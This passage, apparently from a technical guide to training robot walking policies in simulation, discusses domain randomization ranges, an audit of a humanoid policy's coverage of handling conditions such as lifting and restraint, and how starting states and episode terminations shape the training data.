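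A configuration can also list terrain that training never uses. Unitree's file calls its terrain setting "cobblestone road" and includes stairs with steps of up to 23 centimetres, but only flat ground is active. LeggedGym-Ex assigns 60 percent of its terrain to stairs, 35 percent up and 25 percent down, but these percentages do not apply to its default ground type, a flat plane.

Stair settings have no standard. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.terrains.trimesh.mesh_terrains_cfg* leaves the minimum and maximum step height blank, so every developer has to choose them. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) train a Unitree G1 on steps of up to 27 centimetres, compared with the X2's limit of 20.

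A step height inside the range doesn't guarantee success either. It means the policy could practise that height, but only a test shows how well it learned. Yuan and colleagues' 59 percent was for 20-centimetre stairs, the hardest in their training, which the robot had to climb in arbitrary directions. The same policy climbed a 50-centimetre box in every attempt when its view was clear.

Terrain generators produce only ground. Genesis' *Terrain Simulation and Generation* lists nine built-in types: flat, randomly uneven, sloped, wavy, and fractal ground, two kinds of stairs, scattered obstacles, and stepping stones. None includes a table at hand height, a cable, or a hanging rope.

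### Pushes and velocity commands

Push entries represent bumps and shoves, and their frequency varies widely. *Tutorial 4*, a guide on Menlo's forum, pushes the robot every 1 to 3 seconds, while LeggedGym-Ex's default of every 15 seconds allows only one push in a 20-second episode. UniLab specifies pushes as forces instead of changes in velocity, with an example of up to 20 newtons horizontally and 5 vertically. Comparing the two requires the robot's mass and the duration of the push.

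LeggedGym-Ex also has an entry that pushes individual parts of the body, which is closer to a hand on an arm. It is off by default and limited to 10 newtons. LeggedGym-Ex suggests enabling it for crowded spaces, recommends 5 to 15 newtons for four-legged robots, and warns that more than 20 may be unrealistic. The 20-newton threshold is doubtful for the handling in the list of conditions, because it is roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water and an adult dragging a robot away from a table can pull much harder.

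If a policy collapses under disturbances, the same code base's troubleshooting advice is to increase the frequency and speed of pushes. This is reasonable when the disturbance is a shove, but not when someone is holding on to the robot.

Velocity commands represent the motion an operator requests, and their training range can have a gap. Yuan and colleagues command either zero speed or at least 0.5 metres per second, so the Go2 is never trained on commands for a slow walk. Unitree's file lists two ranges for forward speed, 0.1 metres per second either way at the start of training and 1 metre per second at the end. An auditor who copies only the first will underestimate the maximum commanded speed by a factor of ten.

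People are more likely to touch a robot that is standing still, so how often the command is zero during training matters for handling. LeggedGym-Ex commands zero speed in 40 percent of draws and Unitree in 10 percent of simulated copies. In Yuan and colleagues' ordinary command mode, the forward, sideways and turning speeds are each zero with probabilities of 10, 25 and 50 percent. If these draws are independent, all three are zero in about one draw in 80, so the policy gets little training in being pushed while it stands.

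### An audit of the X2's training

The audit checks each real condition on the list against the training configuration. A condition counts as covered if training produces it within the listed ranges. It counts as partly covered if training produces something with similar foot loading, duration and body motion, but a different strength, direction or location. Otherwise it counts as absent. Yu and colleagues' X2 is a good example because their appendix is detailed and includes the rules for ending episodes.

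The first five rows are ordinary working conditions, and the rest come from the list of handling conditions.

| Real condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs with 15 cm steps | Covered | Training steps are 5 to 20 cm high. |
| Walking backward down stairs | Absent | On stairs, training commands only forward walking. |
| Slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 | Covered | The range starts at 0.2. |
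| 5 kg load fixed to the torso | Covered | Training adds up to 12.5 kg and shifts the centre of mass by up to 10 cm. |
| 2 kg bag in one hand | Partly covered | Extra torso mass loads the legs similarly, but the arm carries no bag and nothing swings. |
| Hanging from a frame or crane | Absent | Only the ground supports the robot. |
| Lowering to the floor at start-up | Absent | No upward force takes weight off the feet. |
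| Walking under a slack safety rope | Partly covered | A push resembles a brief sideways tug, but a rope also pulls upwards, and at the shoulders. |
| Rope catching a fall | Absent | There is no rope, and a severe tilt ends the episode. |
| Operator supporting a stand-up from a chair | Absent | There is no chair and no supporting hand. |
| One or two people lifting or carrying the robot | Absent | Nothing lifts the robot. |
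| Handlers helping a fallen robot up | Absent | A severe tilt ends the episode, and nothing pulls the robot upright. |
| One person steering or pulling the robot away | Absent | A push is over at once, and nothing keeps pulling. |
| Several people restraining the robot | Absent | No force lasts, and none acts at several points. |
| Shove from a bystander | Partly covered | Training includes pushes of up to 0.4 m/s, but no harder ones and no second push within seconds. |
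| Arm striking a table | Absent | The tallest object is a 40 cm platform, lower than a tabletop. |
| Leg caught in a cable or undergrowth | Absent | Nothing holds a leg, and a foot that drops too far into a gap ends the episode. |

Of the 12 handling conditions, two are partly covered and ten are absent. Three of the ordinary conditions are covered and one, walking backward down stairs, is partly covered. This gap is easy to miss because the training includes both stairs and backward walking, but never together. Developers can fix it by changing the command range for stairs. Covering each of the ten absent handling conditions requires adding a new force or object to the simulation, and some also require different starting states or terminations.

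Shifting the centre of mass arguably covers part of the effect of a steady pull, since both tip the robot for as long as they last, but it matches only light pulls. For a rough estimate, suppose the X2's torso weighs 10 kilograms, carries the full 12.5 kilograms extra, and has its centre of mass shifted by the full 10 centimetres. Even with these extreme values, the tipping torque is only about 22 newton-metres, the same as from a light tug of 22 newtons one metre above the floor. The shift also stays constant throughout an episode, while a person's pull starts and stops partway through.

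In real-world tests by Yu and colleagues, the policy coped with some conditions outside its training. The X2 crossed a 90-centimetre gap in 17 of 20 attempts and climbed a 45-centimetre platform in 19 of 20, though it had trained on gaps only up to 80 centimetres and platforms only up to 40. It also stayed upright on a wheeled trolley while people shook and twisted it, and when someone pushed it from behind as it went down a staircase, it landed properly on the next step.

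The trolley test is the closest of these to sustained handling because the disturbance continued. But the disturbance reached the robot through its feet, which carried its full weight throughout, and the demonstration had no reported success rate. None of these tests supports a higher mark for the hanging or restraint rows. Yu and colleagues list contact with the upper body as underexplored.

The audit applies only to this research policy. AgiBot may train the controller it ships with the X2 differently, so the table does not explain what happened in the restaurant.

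### Confirm absences in the code

"Absent" in such a table means absent from the published description, and the training itself may include more. Yu and colleagues' table lists noise for the depth camera but none for the joint sensors, and their appendix doesn't give the robot's starting states. Their code might well contain both, so an auditor should record these entries as unknown until someone has checked the code.

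External forces in particular can appear outside a paper's table of friction, mass and pushes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe their curriculum of forces on the G1's hands in the text on their training method. Someone who read only the table would conclude that the training did not include carrying a load by hand, although this was one of its main features.

The force training also made a large difference. In simulation with 2.5-kilogram hands, the full system completed a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in all ten forward attempts. Without the force training, it completed the course in three of ten. The results were the same when the robot walked backward. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

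The details of an added force need checking as carefully as any other range. Zhang and colleagues apply only vertical forces to the hands, like the weight of a load that hangs still. On the real robot, a 2-kilogram load hung from a simple hook, and in one of five runs it swung and the robot failed. They attribute this failure to a shift in the centre of mass beyond what the force curriculum had covered. So the correct result for a hand-carried bag would be "partly covered" for their G1 as well, even though its training goes much further than the X2's.

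If the code is public, as it is for Yuan and colleagues' Go2 controller, an auditor can search it for anything that applies a force, attaches a body or changes the starting state. The auditor also needs to check that each entry has an effect, because it may be turned off, like the pushes on individual body parts in LeggedGym-Ex, or its range may run from zero to zero.

The file may also differ from what actually ran. UniLab keeps ranges in a separate file for each task, but developers can override them in the command that starts the training, for example to turn pushes on or change gravity. Settings also differ between versions. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a set of English notes on Unitree's training settings, gives a friction range of 0.3 to 1.0 and a push every 5 seconds, neither of which matches the Japanese guide. An audit should therefore name the robot, the file and the version rather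 than cite "Unitree's defaults", and should preferably use the settings saved by the training run itself.

A developer can also check coverage by recording what happens in the simulation, which does not depend on reading the code correctly. This involves running the finished policy in its training environment for a few thousand episodes and logging the load on the feet, the tilt of the torso, and every outside force on the arms and legs. It helps to log a sample from early training too, when the robot falls much more often. If neither sample contains a single second in which the feet carry less than half the robot's weight while something else holds it up, the training almost certainly does not cover suspension, whatever the configuration lists.

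## Choose the randomization ranges

An audit can show that a configuration varies torso mass by −1 to 3 kilograms, but seldom why anyone picked those numbers. Muratore and colleagues say the details of randomizing a simulator are crucial but that researchers rarely discuss them. Ranges come from measurements, guesses about how people will use the robot, another project's settings, failures on the hardware, or an algorithm that adjusts them during training. Many configurations combine several of these sources.

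### Ranges set by hand

Menlo's documentation for its walking robot Asimov gives a reason for every range it lists. Menlo varies joint zero positions by 0.02 radians to represent calibration error, and PD gains by 10 percent because motors respond differently. It delays observations by up to two steps because timing on the robot's internal data bus fluctuates, and it measured that fluctuation before choosing the range. It keeps limb lengths fixed because the design files already matched the hardware closely.

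Reasons like these make a configuration easier to check and to update when a part changes, and they make doubtful entries easier to spot. Menlo varies Asimov's foot friction from 1.0 to 1.5 to represent different surfaces, but LeggedGym-Ex's tuning guide lists only 0.6 to 0.8 for rubber on wood. If the simulator uses Menlo's values unchanged, training never includes friction as low as that of a wooden floor.

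Developers can measure the robot in the workshop, but its loads and floors depend on where it works, so they have to estimate those. The estimates differ a lot. Yu and colleagues add up to 12.5 kilograms to the X2's torso, while Zhang and colleagues add up to 3 kilograms to the G1's. A sensible starting point for the upper limit is the heaviest load on the list of real conditions, plus some margin for loads missing from the list.

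Copying another project's settings is quicker. *CrossBFM* (2026) and *ViLoMan* (2026), two projects on whole-body control of humanoids, both vary foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and push the robot sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second. Their pushes also add the same rotation, up to 0.52 radians per second (roughly 30 degrees) in roll and pitch and 0.78 (roughly 45 degrees) in yaw. The two teams more likely took both figures from a common source than arrived at them independently.

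Inherited values are a good starting point because they have usually worked on some real robot, but they can have a different effect on a different robot. For example, changing a robot's velocity by 0.5 metres per second takes an impulse of 17.5 newton-seconds if it weighs 35 kilograms and 50 newton-seconds if it weighs 100, so the same setting pushes the heavier robot much harder.

Developers also revise ranges after problems on the real robot. In *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to move in the style of recorded people, policies that worked in simulation walked with stiff ankles on the real robot and stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, so the developers added rougher ground to the training. For another robot, Atlas R1, they randomized joint friction because its ankle mechanism tends to stick.

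Hardware trials can also justify removing an entry. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from randomizing motor gains on a self-balancing bicycle. The developers preferred to randomize a few parameters over wide ranges because these were easier to tune. Their choice of parameters may not carry over to legged robots, but the tuning problem is the same.

Learning from failures provides evidence from the actual robot, but the robot has to fail first, and then someone has to work out why.

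### Static friction in a six-legged robot

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe how much work that can take. Their robot, Lenovo's six-legged Saturn Lite, weighs 32 kilograms. They first trained it with the usual joint parameters (inertia, damping, PD gains and motor strength). With the resulting policy, the real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward.

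The team then measured the lower-leg motors and compared them with those of Unitree's four-legged Go1. Their static friction, the resistance a joint has to overcome before it moves, was about nine times as high. It was 0.98 percent of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.13 percent for the Go1. Removing the waterproof seals reduced the friction by 70 percent.

Training failed with the measured friction in the simulator because the robots stood still. Hu and colleagues suspect that the untrained policy's irregular movements were too weak to overcome the friction. Introducing the friction in small steps produced a policy that jittered badly on the hardware. A wide range, from zero to 1.2 times the measured value, worked because it gave some simulated robots almost no friction, so they could start learning.

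Hu and colleagues compared three approaches on the real robot. Without static friction in training, the robot still fell when walking forward. With a neural network trained to imitate the real motors, it walked forward unsteadily on flat ground but could not climb stairs. With randomized static friction, it walked steadily and climbed the stairs. They give no success rates, and one percent of maximum torque is small, so this comparison is the main evidence that friction was the cause.

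A test in a second simulator would have led to the wrong choice. The policy trained without static friction performed best there, while the one that later succeeded on the hardware jittered and jumped.

### Measuring the robot precisely

Some researchers think that careful measurement can replace randomization of the robot's own properties. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, call their version PACE. They fix the robot's torso in the air so that its legs swing freely, command all the joints to oscillate at a steadily rising frequency, and record the joint angles for about 20 seconds. They then replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameter values and search for the values that minimize the average squared error:

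$$\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the list of joint angles at the $i$-th of $k$ moments. The search fits four values per joint (inertia, damping, constant friction and an error in the zero position) and one delay for the whole robot. That is $4n+1$ values for $n$ joints, or 49 for a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics card. Including constant friction matters because it is close to what Saturn Lite's original list lacked.

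The team tested the fitted values on ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 53 kilograms. A policy trained on the robot's design data alone failed to walk forward at a commanded 1 metre per second, and a crane caught the robot. A policy trained with the fitted values reached about 0.85 metres per second. A policy trained with an existing neural network model of the motors did about as well, but that model needs more data and torque sensors. None of the three policies was trained with randomized dynamics, so the experiment shows that measurement was sufficient for this robot, but not how well randomization would have done.

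Bjelonic and colleagues still randomized pushes, ground friction and terrain, which can't be measured from a recording of swinging legs. The torso's mass can't be measured from the recording either, because the torso doesn't move. The robot hangs in the air during the recording, but the training doesn't simulate this suspension because no balancing policy runs during the recording and the simulated robots used for training walk on the ground.

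Measurements also go out of date. Bjelonic and colleagues note that temperature and ageing change the fitted values. A waterproof joint whose seals wear down is a good candidate for a randomization range even after someone has measured it.

### The dispute over how much to randomize

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, by Zhaoming Xie and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against routine randomization. Xie and colleagues transferred walking policies directly to the Laikago, a four-legged Unitree robot, without randomization, although an earlier project had failed even with it. They then increased one difficulty at a time and recorded the highest level at which the robot stayed balanced for ten seconds.

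In simulation, the trotting policies tolerated 9 kilograms of extra mass on average, 17 milliseconds of delay, and a constant sideways force of 50 newtons for five seconds. The real robot carried 10 kilograms while trotting and tolerated 16 milliseconds of delay. Training included none of these disturbances, so a policy can cope with a moderate sustained force without training on it. The team did not measure the force limit on the real robot.

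To explain the earlier failure, the researchers copied two design choices from that work. One set of policies received no measurement of the torso's velocity, and another used stiff joints, with a proportional gain of 160 instead of 40. They trained each set with and without randomized mass, inertia, gain and delay. All four versions failed on the real robot. The table gives the limits in simulation, averaged over three policies.

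| Limit in simulation | No velocity measurement, not randomized | No velocity measurement, randomized | Stiff joints, not randomized | Stiff joints, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass | 18 kg | 9 kg | 18 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| Sideways force for 5 s | 22 N | 13 N | 18 N | 12 N |

Randomization helped only with delay. Tolerance of extra mass fell even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. For the stiff joints, that drop is uncertain because the unrandomized policies differed so much from one another. The Laikago's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so randomization had made the policies less tolerant of other changes in exchange for protection against delay that the robot did not need.

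The study covers one robot with an accurate model and little delay. Xie and colleagues note that the Minitaur's delay did need randomizing.

Much of the apparent disagreement concerns the robot's own body. If a manufacturer knows a robot's mass to within 5 percent, as for the Laikago, measurement error cannot justify a wide mass range, though the loads the robot will carry may. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Bjelonic and colleagues show that developers can do without variety in floors, loads and outside forces, the conditions in which coverage gaps for handling arise.

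### Random torques in place of a parameter list

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, avoid most of the choices by disturbing the joints directly. Their method, extended random force injection (ERFI), adds random torques to the output of the PD formula during training:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_r + \tau_o$$

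The simulator draws the torque $\tau_r$ at every control step and the torque $\tau_o$ once per episode. Because $\tau_r$ changes rapidly, it makes joints respond earlier or later than expected, as delay and friction do. $\tau_o$ stays constant through the episode and resembles a payload or a calibration error. With ANYmal's gain of 80 newton-metres per radian, an offset of 20 newton-metres is equivalent to moving the target by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. In the version that worked best, half the simulated robots received only $\tau_r$ and the other half only $\tau_o$. Developers only have to choose the maximum size of each torque.

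The team tested policies on 50 random staircases for each setting, in a different simulator. They trained with ANYmal's main body at 27 kilograms and tested with masses from 22 to 65 kilograms. Across these masses, ERFI's success rate was on average 53 percent higher than that of random torques without the constant offset. It was often close to, and sometimes higher than, that of a policy trained with a motor model and extensive randomization. The physical ANYmal walked with an unmodelled arm on its back.

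Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why such a substitution can work. Changing a simulator parameter changes the robot's motion, and some extra torque would have produced the same change. If $\bar{M}$, $\bar{C}$, $\bar{G}$ and $\bar{\tau}_{\text{contact}}$ describe the unmodified robot's inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contacts, then

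$$\bar{M}\ddot{q} + \bar{C} + \bar{G} + \bar{\tau}_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\xi)$$

where $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ stands for the combined effect of all the randomized parameters $\xi$ in state $s$. The simulator's equations fix the form that $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ can take. If the simulator has no springs in the joints, no choice of ranges produces a springy joint.

Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with small neural networks whose weights they draw at random for each episode and never train. They compared this method with ordinary randomization and ERFI on TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms.

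| Test | Ordinary randomization | ERFI | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the standard ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with ranges widened by 10% | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springs added to the joints, commanded 0.8 m/s | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | All policies fell | Mixed | All policies succeeded |

Going slightly beyond the ranges reduced the ordinary policies' performance by less than five percentage points, but an element missing from training stopped them completely. The size of the second effect depends on the test, because the springs were stiff and the policies moved at only 0.42 metres per second in that simulator even without them. The results also conflict with those of Campanaro and colleagues on how ERFI compares with ordinary randomization, which suggests that ERFI's two numbers need tuning for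 each robot.

Random joint torques still do not cover lifting or restraint. A motor applies equal and opposite torques to the two parts it connects, so joint torques cannot hold the robot up unless its feet press on something. Cha and colleagues also apply external forces to the torso, but only up to 80 newtons. Even if they pointed straight up, these forces would take only about 8 percent of TOCABI's weight off its feet. Campanaro and colleagues left such forces out because more than 5 newtons on ANYmal's body made it adopt a wasteful hopping gait.

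### Ranges that adjust during training

*Automatic domain randomization* (ADR) widens a range for as long as the policy copes with its limits. The method comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) and works as follows:

1. Set both limits of every range to the value measured on the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper limit. Draw the others from their current ranges.
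3. Run the policy and store its score in a list for that limit.
4. When the list is long enough, average the scores and empty it.
5. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move it inward. Otherwise leave it.

Ordinary training episodes run alongside these tests. Suppose friction starts at 0.8 and the step is 0.05. Once the policy scores well at 0.8, the lower limit drops to 0.75 and keeps falling until the robot slips too often. *DeXtreme* (2022), which also trains a robot hand, averages up to 256 results per limit. It widens the range when the average is above 20 consecutive successes and narrows it when the average is below 5.

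Automatic domain randomization (ADR) removes the need to guess each range and lets the policy start in easy conditions. But it requires choosing a score that counts as "good enough", and it can use a great deal of simulation. The Rubik's cube policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. ADR also uses no information about the real world beyond the starting values, so a range may grow far past anything the robot will meet, or stop growing before it covers a floor in the building where the robot will work.

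Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, object that ADR spends much of its data at the limits and adjusts one parameter at a time. Their alternative, DORAEMON, looks for the most spread-out distribution that still leaves the policy successful often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha$$

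Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of simulator parameters, and its entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures its spread. $\mathcal{G}$ is the success rate of the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the minimum the developer accepts, 0.5 in the reported experiments. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the policy and searches for a wider distribution close to the current one. It estimates the success rate under the new distribution by reweighting existing episodes, so an episode whose parameters are twice as likely under the new distribution as under the current one counts twice. If success has fallen below $\alpha$, the algorithm first moves to an easier distribution.

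Tiboni and colleagues randomized 17 parameters to test DORAEMON on a robot arm that had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. On the real arm, DORAEMON got the box within 3 centimetres of the target in 60 percent of 30 attempts, compared with 27 percent for ADR and 13 percent for training without randomization. These results are little evidence of how well DORAEMON works for walking, which the team tested only on simple simulated bodies.

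Other methods fit the distribution to recordings of the real robot. *DROPO* (2022) starts with a fixed set of recorded states and actions. For each, it simulates what would happen next under many parameter values, then adjusts the distribution's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_t \log p_{\text{sim}}\left(s_{t+1}^{\text{real}} \mid s_t, a_t, \phi\right)$$

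It trains the policy only after that. SimOpt, an earlier method from Chebotar and colleagues (2019), alternates between training the policy and updating the distribution to reduce the difference between real and simulated movements. This requires running unfinished policies on the hardware, which Muratore and colleagues identify as the most likely point of failure in methods of this kind.

Fitting to data keeps the ranges realistic, but only for the conditions in the recording. If the robot carried nothing during the recording, the best-fitting mass range will be narrow and centred on the unloaded robot's mass. Developers then have to widen it to cover the loads they expect.

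### The cost of wide ranges

Ranges that are too wide at the start of training can keep a policy from learning. When Tiboni and colleagues trained the box-pushing arm on the widest distribution from the start, all ten policies failed to learn anything useful, and none of the real-world attempts succeeded. With too much variety, an untrained policy rarely does anything that works across the conditions it meets, and it learns little from the reward.

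Menlo kept Asimov's body mass fixed during initial training because varying it broadly made learning to walk less stable. This is a reasonable tradeoff, but any load on the body is outside the training range until a later stage adds it. *HuMBLE* similarly starts training on flat ground, so that rough terrain doesn't interfere while the policy learns the intended style of movement.

Wide ranges can also make a policy too conservative. When Xie and colleagues trained the Laikago to trot with randomized dynamics, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. A policy with no information about motor strength needs a gait that works with both strong and weak motors, and that gait is usually slower. A history of recent observations helps, because the policy can infer some of the hidden properties from how the robot has responded.

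Bjelonic and colleagues make a similar argument about energy. With fitted dynamics and no randomization, ANYmal walked with straighter knees and used 32 percent less energy per metre, relative to its weight, than in their group's earlier tests. But the earlier tests used an older version of the robot and a different reward, so the saving cannot all be due to the lack of randomization.

Each additional parameter also increases the number of tests needed for thorough coverage. With ten values per parameter, testing every combination takes ten tests for one parameter and a million for six.

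### A load outside the mass range

Suppose the owner of a G1 replaces its hands with heavier ones that weigh 1.5 kilograms each. Zhang and colleagues vary the mass of each body part from 0.9 to 1.2 times its standard value and add up to 3 kilograms to the torso. Leaving aside their separate training with forces on the hands, if the simulated hand weighs 0.5 kilograms, training covers hands of up to 0.6 kilograms, so the new hands are outside the range.

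The extra 2 kilograms at the hands tips the robot forward because the hands are in front of the body. Checking only the robot's total mass would not reveal this, since the increase is less than the 3 kilograms added to the torso. At 30 centimetres ahead of the ankles, the extra mass produces a torque of about 5.9 newton-metres. Zhang and colleagues also move the torso's centre of mass forward by up to 2.5 centimetres, but for a torso of 13 kilograms including the added mass, that produces only about 3.2 newton-metres.

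The problem is likely to appear first in the arms. An extra kilogram held 30 centimetres from the shoulder requires about 2.9 newton-metres more torque. With a gain of 40 newton-metres per radian, the arm sags about four degrees unless the policy raises the target. The robot may also lean or creep forward when told to stand still, and take extra steps after stopping. Swinging a hand three times as heavy produces three times the reaction on the torso, so turning and fast walking may fail before slow walking does.

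A heavy backpack mainly affects the legs. If one bent leg carries all the weight, and the weight acts 10 centimetres from the knee, a 6-kilogram pack adds 5.9 newton-metres of torque there. At the knee gain of 150 given earlier, the knee bends about two degrees further than it would without the pack, twice the maximum under a 3-kilogram limit. Stairs are a likely place for a fall because the knees may already be close to their torque limit.

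To check whether the mass range is responsible, a developer can add the measured load to the simulated robot, where it sits on the real one, and run the same policy. If the simulated robot leans and falls in the same way, widening the range and retraining is a sensible fix. If it walks normally, something else may be wrong, although a policy can sometimes handle a load in simulation that it can't handle on the real robot. Xie and colleagues' pacing policies carried 20 kilograms on average in simulation, but the one they tried on the real Laikago carried only 8.

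### Several extremes at once

Ranges that are wide enough individually can still leave out combinations. Consider three parameters that the simulator draws independently and uniformly, and a robot that has all three in the worst tenth of their ranges. The probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

so in a training run with 4,096 simulated robots, about four are in this position at any time. In Yu and colleagues' X2 training, for example, these would be robots with a friction coefficient below about 0.3, more than 11 kilograms of added mass, and motors at less than 84 percent of their standard strength.

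By contrast, about 1,100 robots have at least one of the three in its worst tenth. The policy therefore trains often on each problem separately but rarely on all three together. Failing on the four robots that combine them barely lowers the average reward.

If the simulator draws the values once for the whole run, the number of such robots also depends on chance, and about one run in 60 would contain none. With five parameters instead of three, the expected number falls to 0.04, and 24 out of 25 runs would contain none. Redrawing the values for each episode ensures that the combination eventually occurs, but its share of the training stays the same.

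Real extremes often occur together. A robot at the end of a shift may have hot motors and a low battery while it carries a full load across a wet floor. Sampling each parameter independently produces such combinations less often than they occur in practice. ADR does not solve this problem, since it holds one parameter at its limit while drawing the others as usual, and DORAEMON's distributions are also independent. A developer who expects a particular combination can assign it to a fixed share of the simulated robots. Five percent of 4,096 robots is about 200, enough for the policy to train on the combination regularly.

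### Quantities nobody has listed

All of these methods start from a list of quantities. ADR picks a parameter from the list and moves its limits. DORAEMON spreads a distribution over the same list, and DROPO and PACE look for the values that best match a recording. ERFI shortens the list to two torques. None of them can add a quantity that is missing from the list, such as rope tension. For Saturn Lite, people added static friction to the training simulation after they watched the robot fall and measured its motors.

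Adding the missing quantity may not be enough for an automatic method either. Suppose a developer adds an upward rope force to the simulation and lets ADR choose its range, with success defined as walking at the commanded speed. As the rope takes more weight, the feet lose their grip and the score falls, so ADR stops widening the range well before the robot hangs free. Because no policy can walk in the air, the developer has to reward a different behavior to include suspension, such as keeping the legs still.

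## Set the starting states and the rules that end an episode

If every episode starts with the robot standing and ends when it falls, the policy gets no training in getting up, whatever the randomization ranges are. A formula shows how starting states and termination rules affect the training data.

Let $B$ be a set of states, such as all those in which the torso lies on the ground, and let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode. The share of the training data that falls in $B$ is

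$$d(B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in B)\right]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(s_t \in B)$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ belongs to $B$ and 0 otherwise. Starting some episodes inside $B$ raises this share directly. A termination that ends the episode as soon as the robot enters $B$ limits the sum to one step at most.

### Typical starts and terminations

Menlo turns Asimov to face any direction at a reset, but tilts it by no more than 0.15 radians (about nine degrees) forward or backward and 0.1 radians (about six degrees) sideways. NVIDIA's training code for ANYmal, which the documentation of the robot-learning library Rofunc reproduces, starts the torso in the same orientation every time and multiplies each joint's standing angle by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A knee that stands at 0.8 radians can therefore start anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2 radians,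 but a joint that stands at zero always starts at zero.

The same code ends an episode when the contact force on the torso exceeds 1 newton or time runs out, and developers can add knee contact as another condition. Humanoid projects often use posture instead. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ends an episode if the torso tilts too far, or if the torso or certain other body parts sink too low.

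Such rules save computing time, because a simulated robot stuck on its back takes as much of it as one that walks. Robohub's *towards a virtual stuntman* notes that practitioners often end episodes early to make simulation more efficient.

Early termination also simplifies the reward. A robot that falls at step 400 of 1,000 loses the reward for the remaining 600 steps, which discourages falling even without a separate penalty. This works only if the reward per step is usually positive. If it is mostly negative, the policy can earn a higher total by falling quickly. Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019), in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bounded their cost function. NVIDIA's code sets any negative total to zero before adding the termination reward or penalty.

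Third, without terminations, most of the early data would show robots struggling on the floor, and the network would use much of its capacity on states that have little to do with walking.

### DeepMimic and the case for early termination

This last argument comes from *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to imitate recorded motions such as walks, kicks and backflips. Earlier projects had ended episodes at a fall, but *DeepMimic* measured how much this mattered. It also introduced the name "reference state initialization" for starting each episode at a random moment of the recorded motion, though earlier work on simulated walking and manipulation had used similar strategies.

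A backflip shows why the starting state matters. A character that always starts on its feet has to learn the jump first, but jumping without landing well earns less reward than not jumping. If some episodes start in mid-air, the character can learn to land before it learns to jump.

The table gives each policy's score as a fraction of the maximum. All tests started from a fixed pose, with early termination switched off.

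| Motion | Trained with both | Early termination only | Reference starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, characters tended to fall over and imitate the motion on the ground. Removing it halved the scores for acrobatics but made almost no difference to walking. The results mostly come from single training runs, and a character that copies a recorded walk gets more guidance than a robot that has to find its own gait. Still, the results suggest that loosening the terminations for a walking policy may waste computing time without making the policy worse.

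The scores can also be misleading. The backflip policy trained without reference starts scored 0.730, but it hopped backward and stayed upright instead of flipping.

### How much falling the data contains

Suppose that a policy acts 50 times a second and that an episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. Late in training, 5 percent of episodes end in a fall. Each fall takes 0.6 seconds, or 30 steps, from the loss of balance until the torso touches the ground and a termination ends the episode. The share of steps that show a falling robot is then about

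$$\frac{0.05 \times 30}{1000} = 0.0015$$

or 0.15 percent. (The exact figure is slightly higher because episodes with a fall are shorter.) With 4,096 simulated robots, one round of episodes contains about 205 falls and 6,100 steps of falling, out of roughly four million steps. None of them shows what follows the fall, because all 205 episodes stop when the torso touches the ground.

Now suppose the developer removes the termination and the robots cannot get up. If falls happen halfway through an episode on average, robots with a trained policy spend about 2.5 percent of all steps lying on the ground, so the policy could get some experience of the floor in a small share of its steps. At the start of training, when an untrained robot might fall within a second, the figure is about 95 percent, which is why developers are reluctant to include that experience that early.

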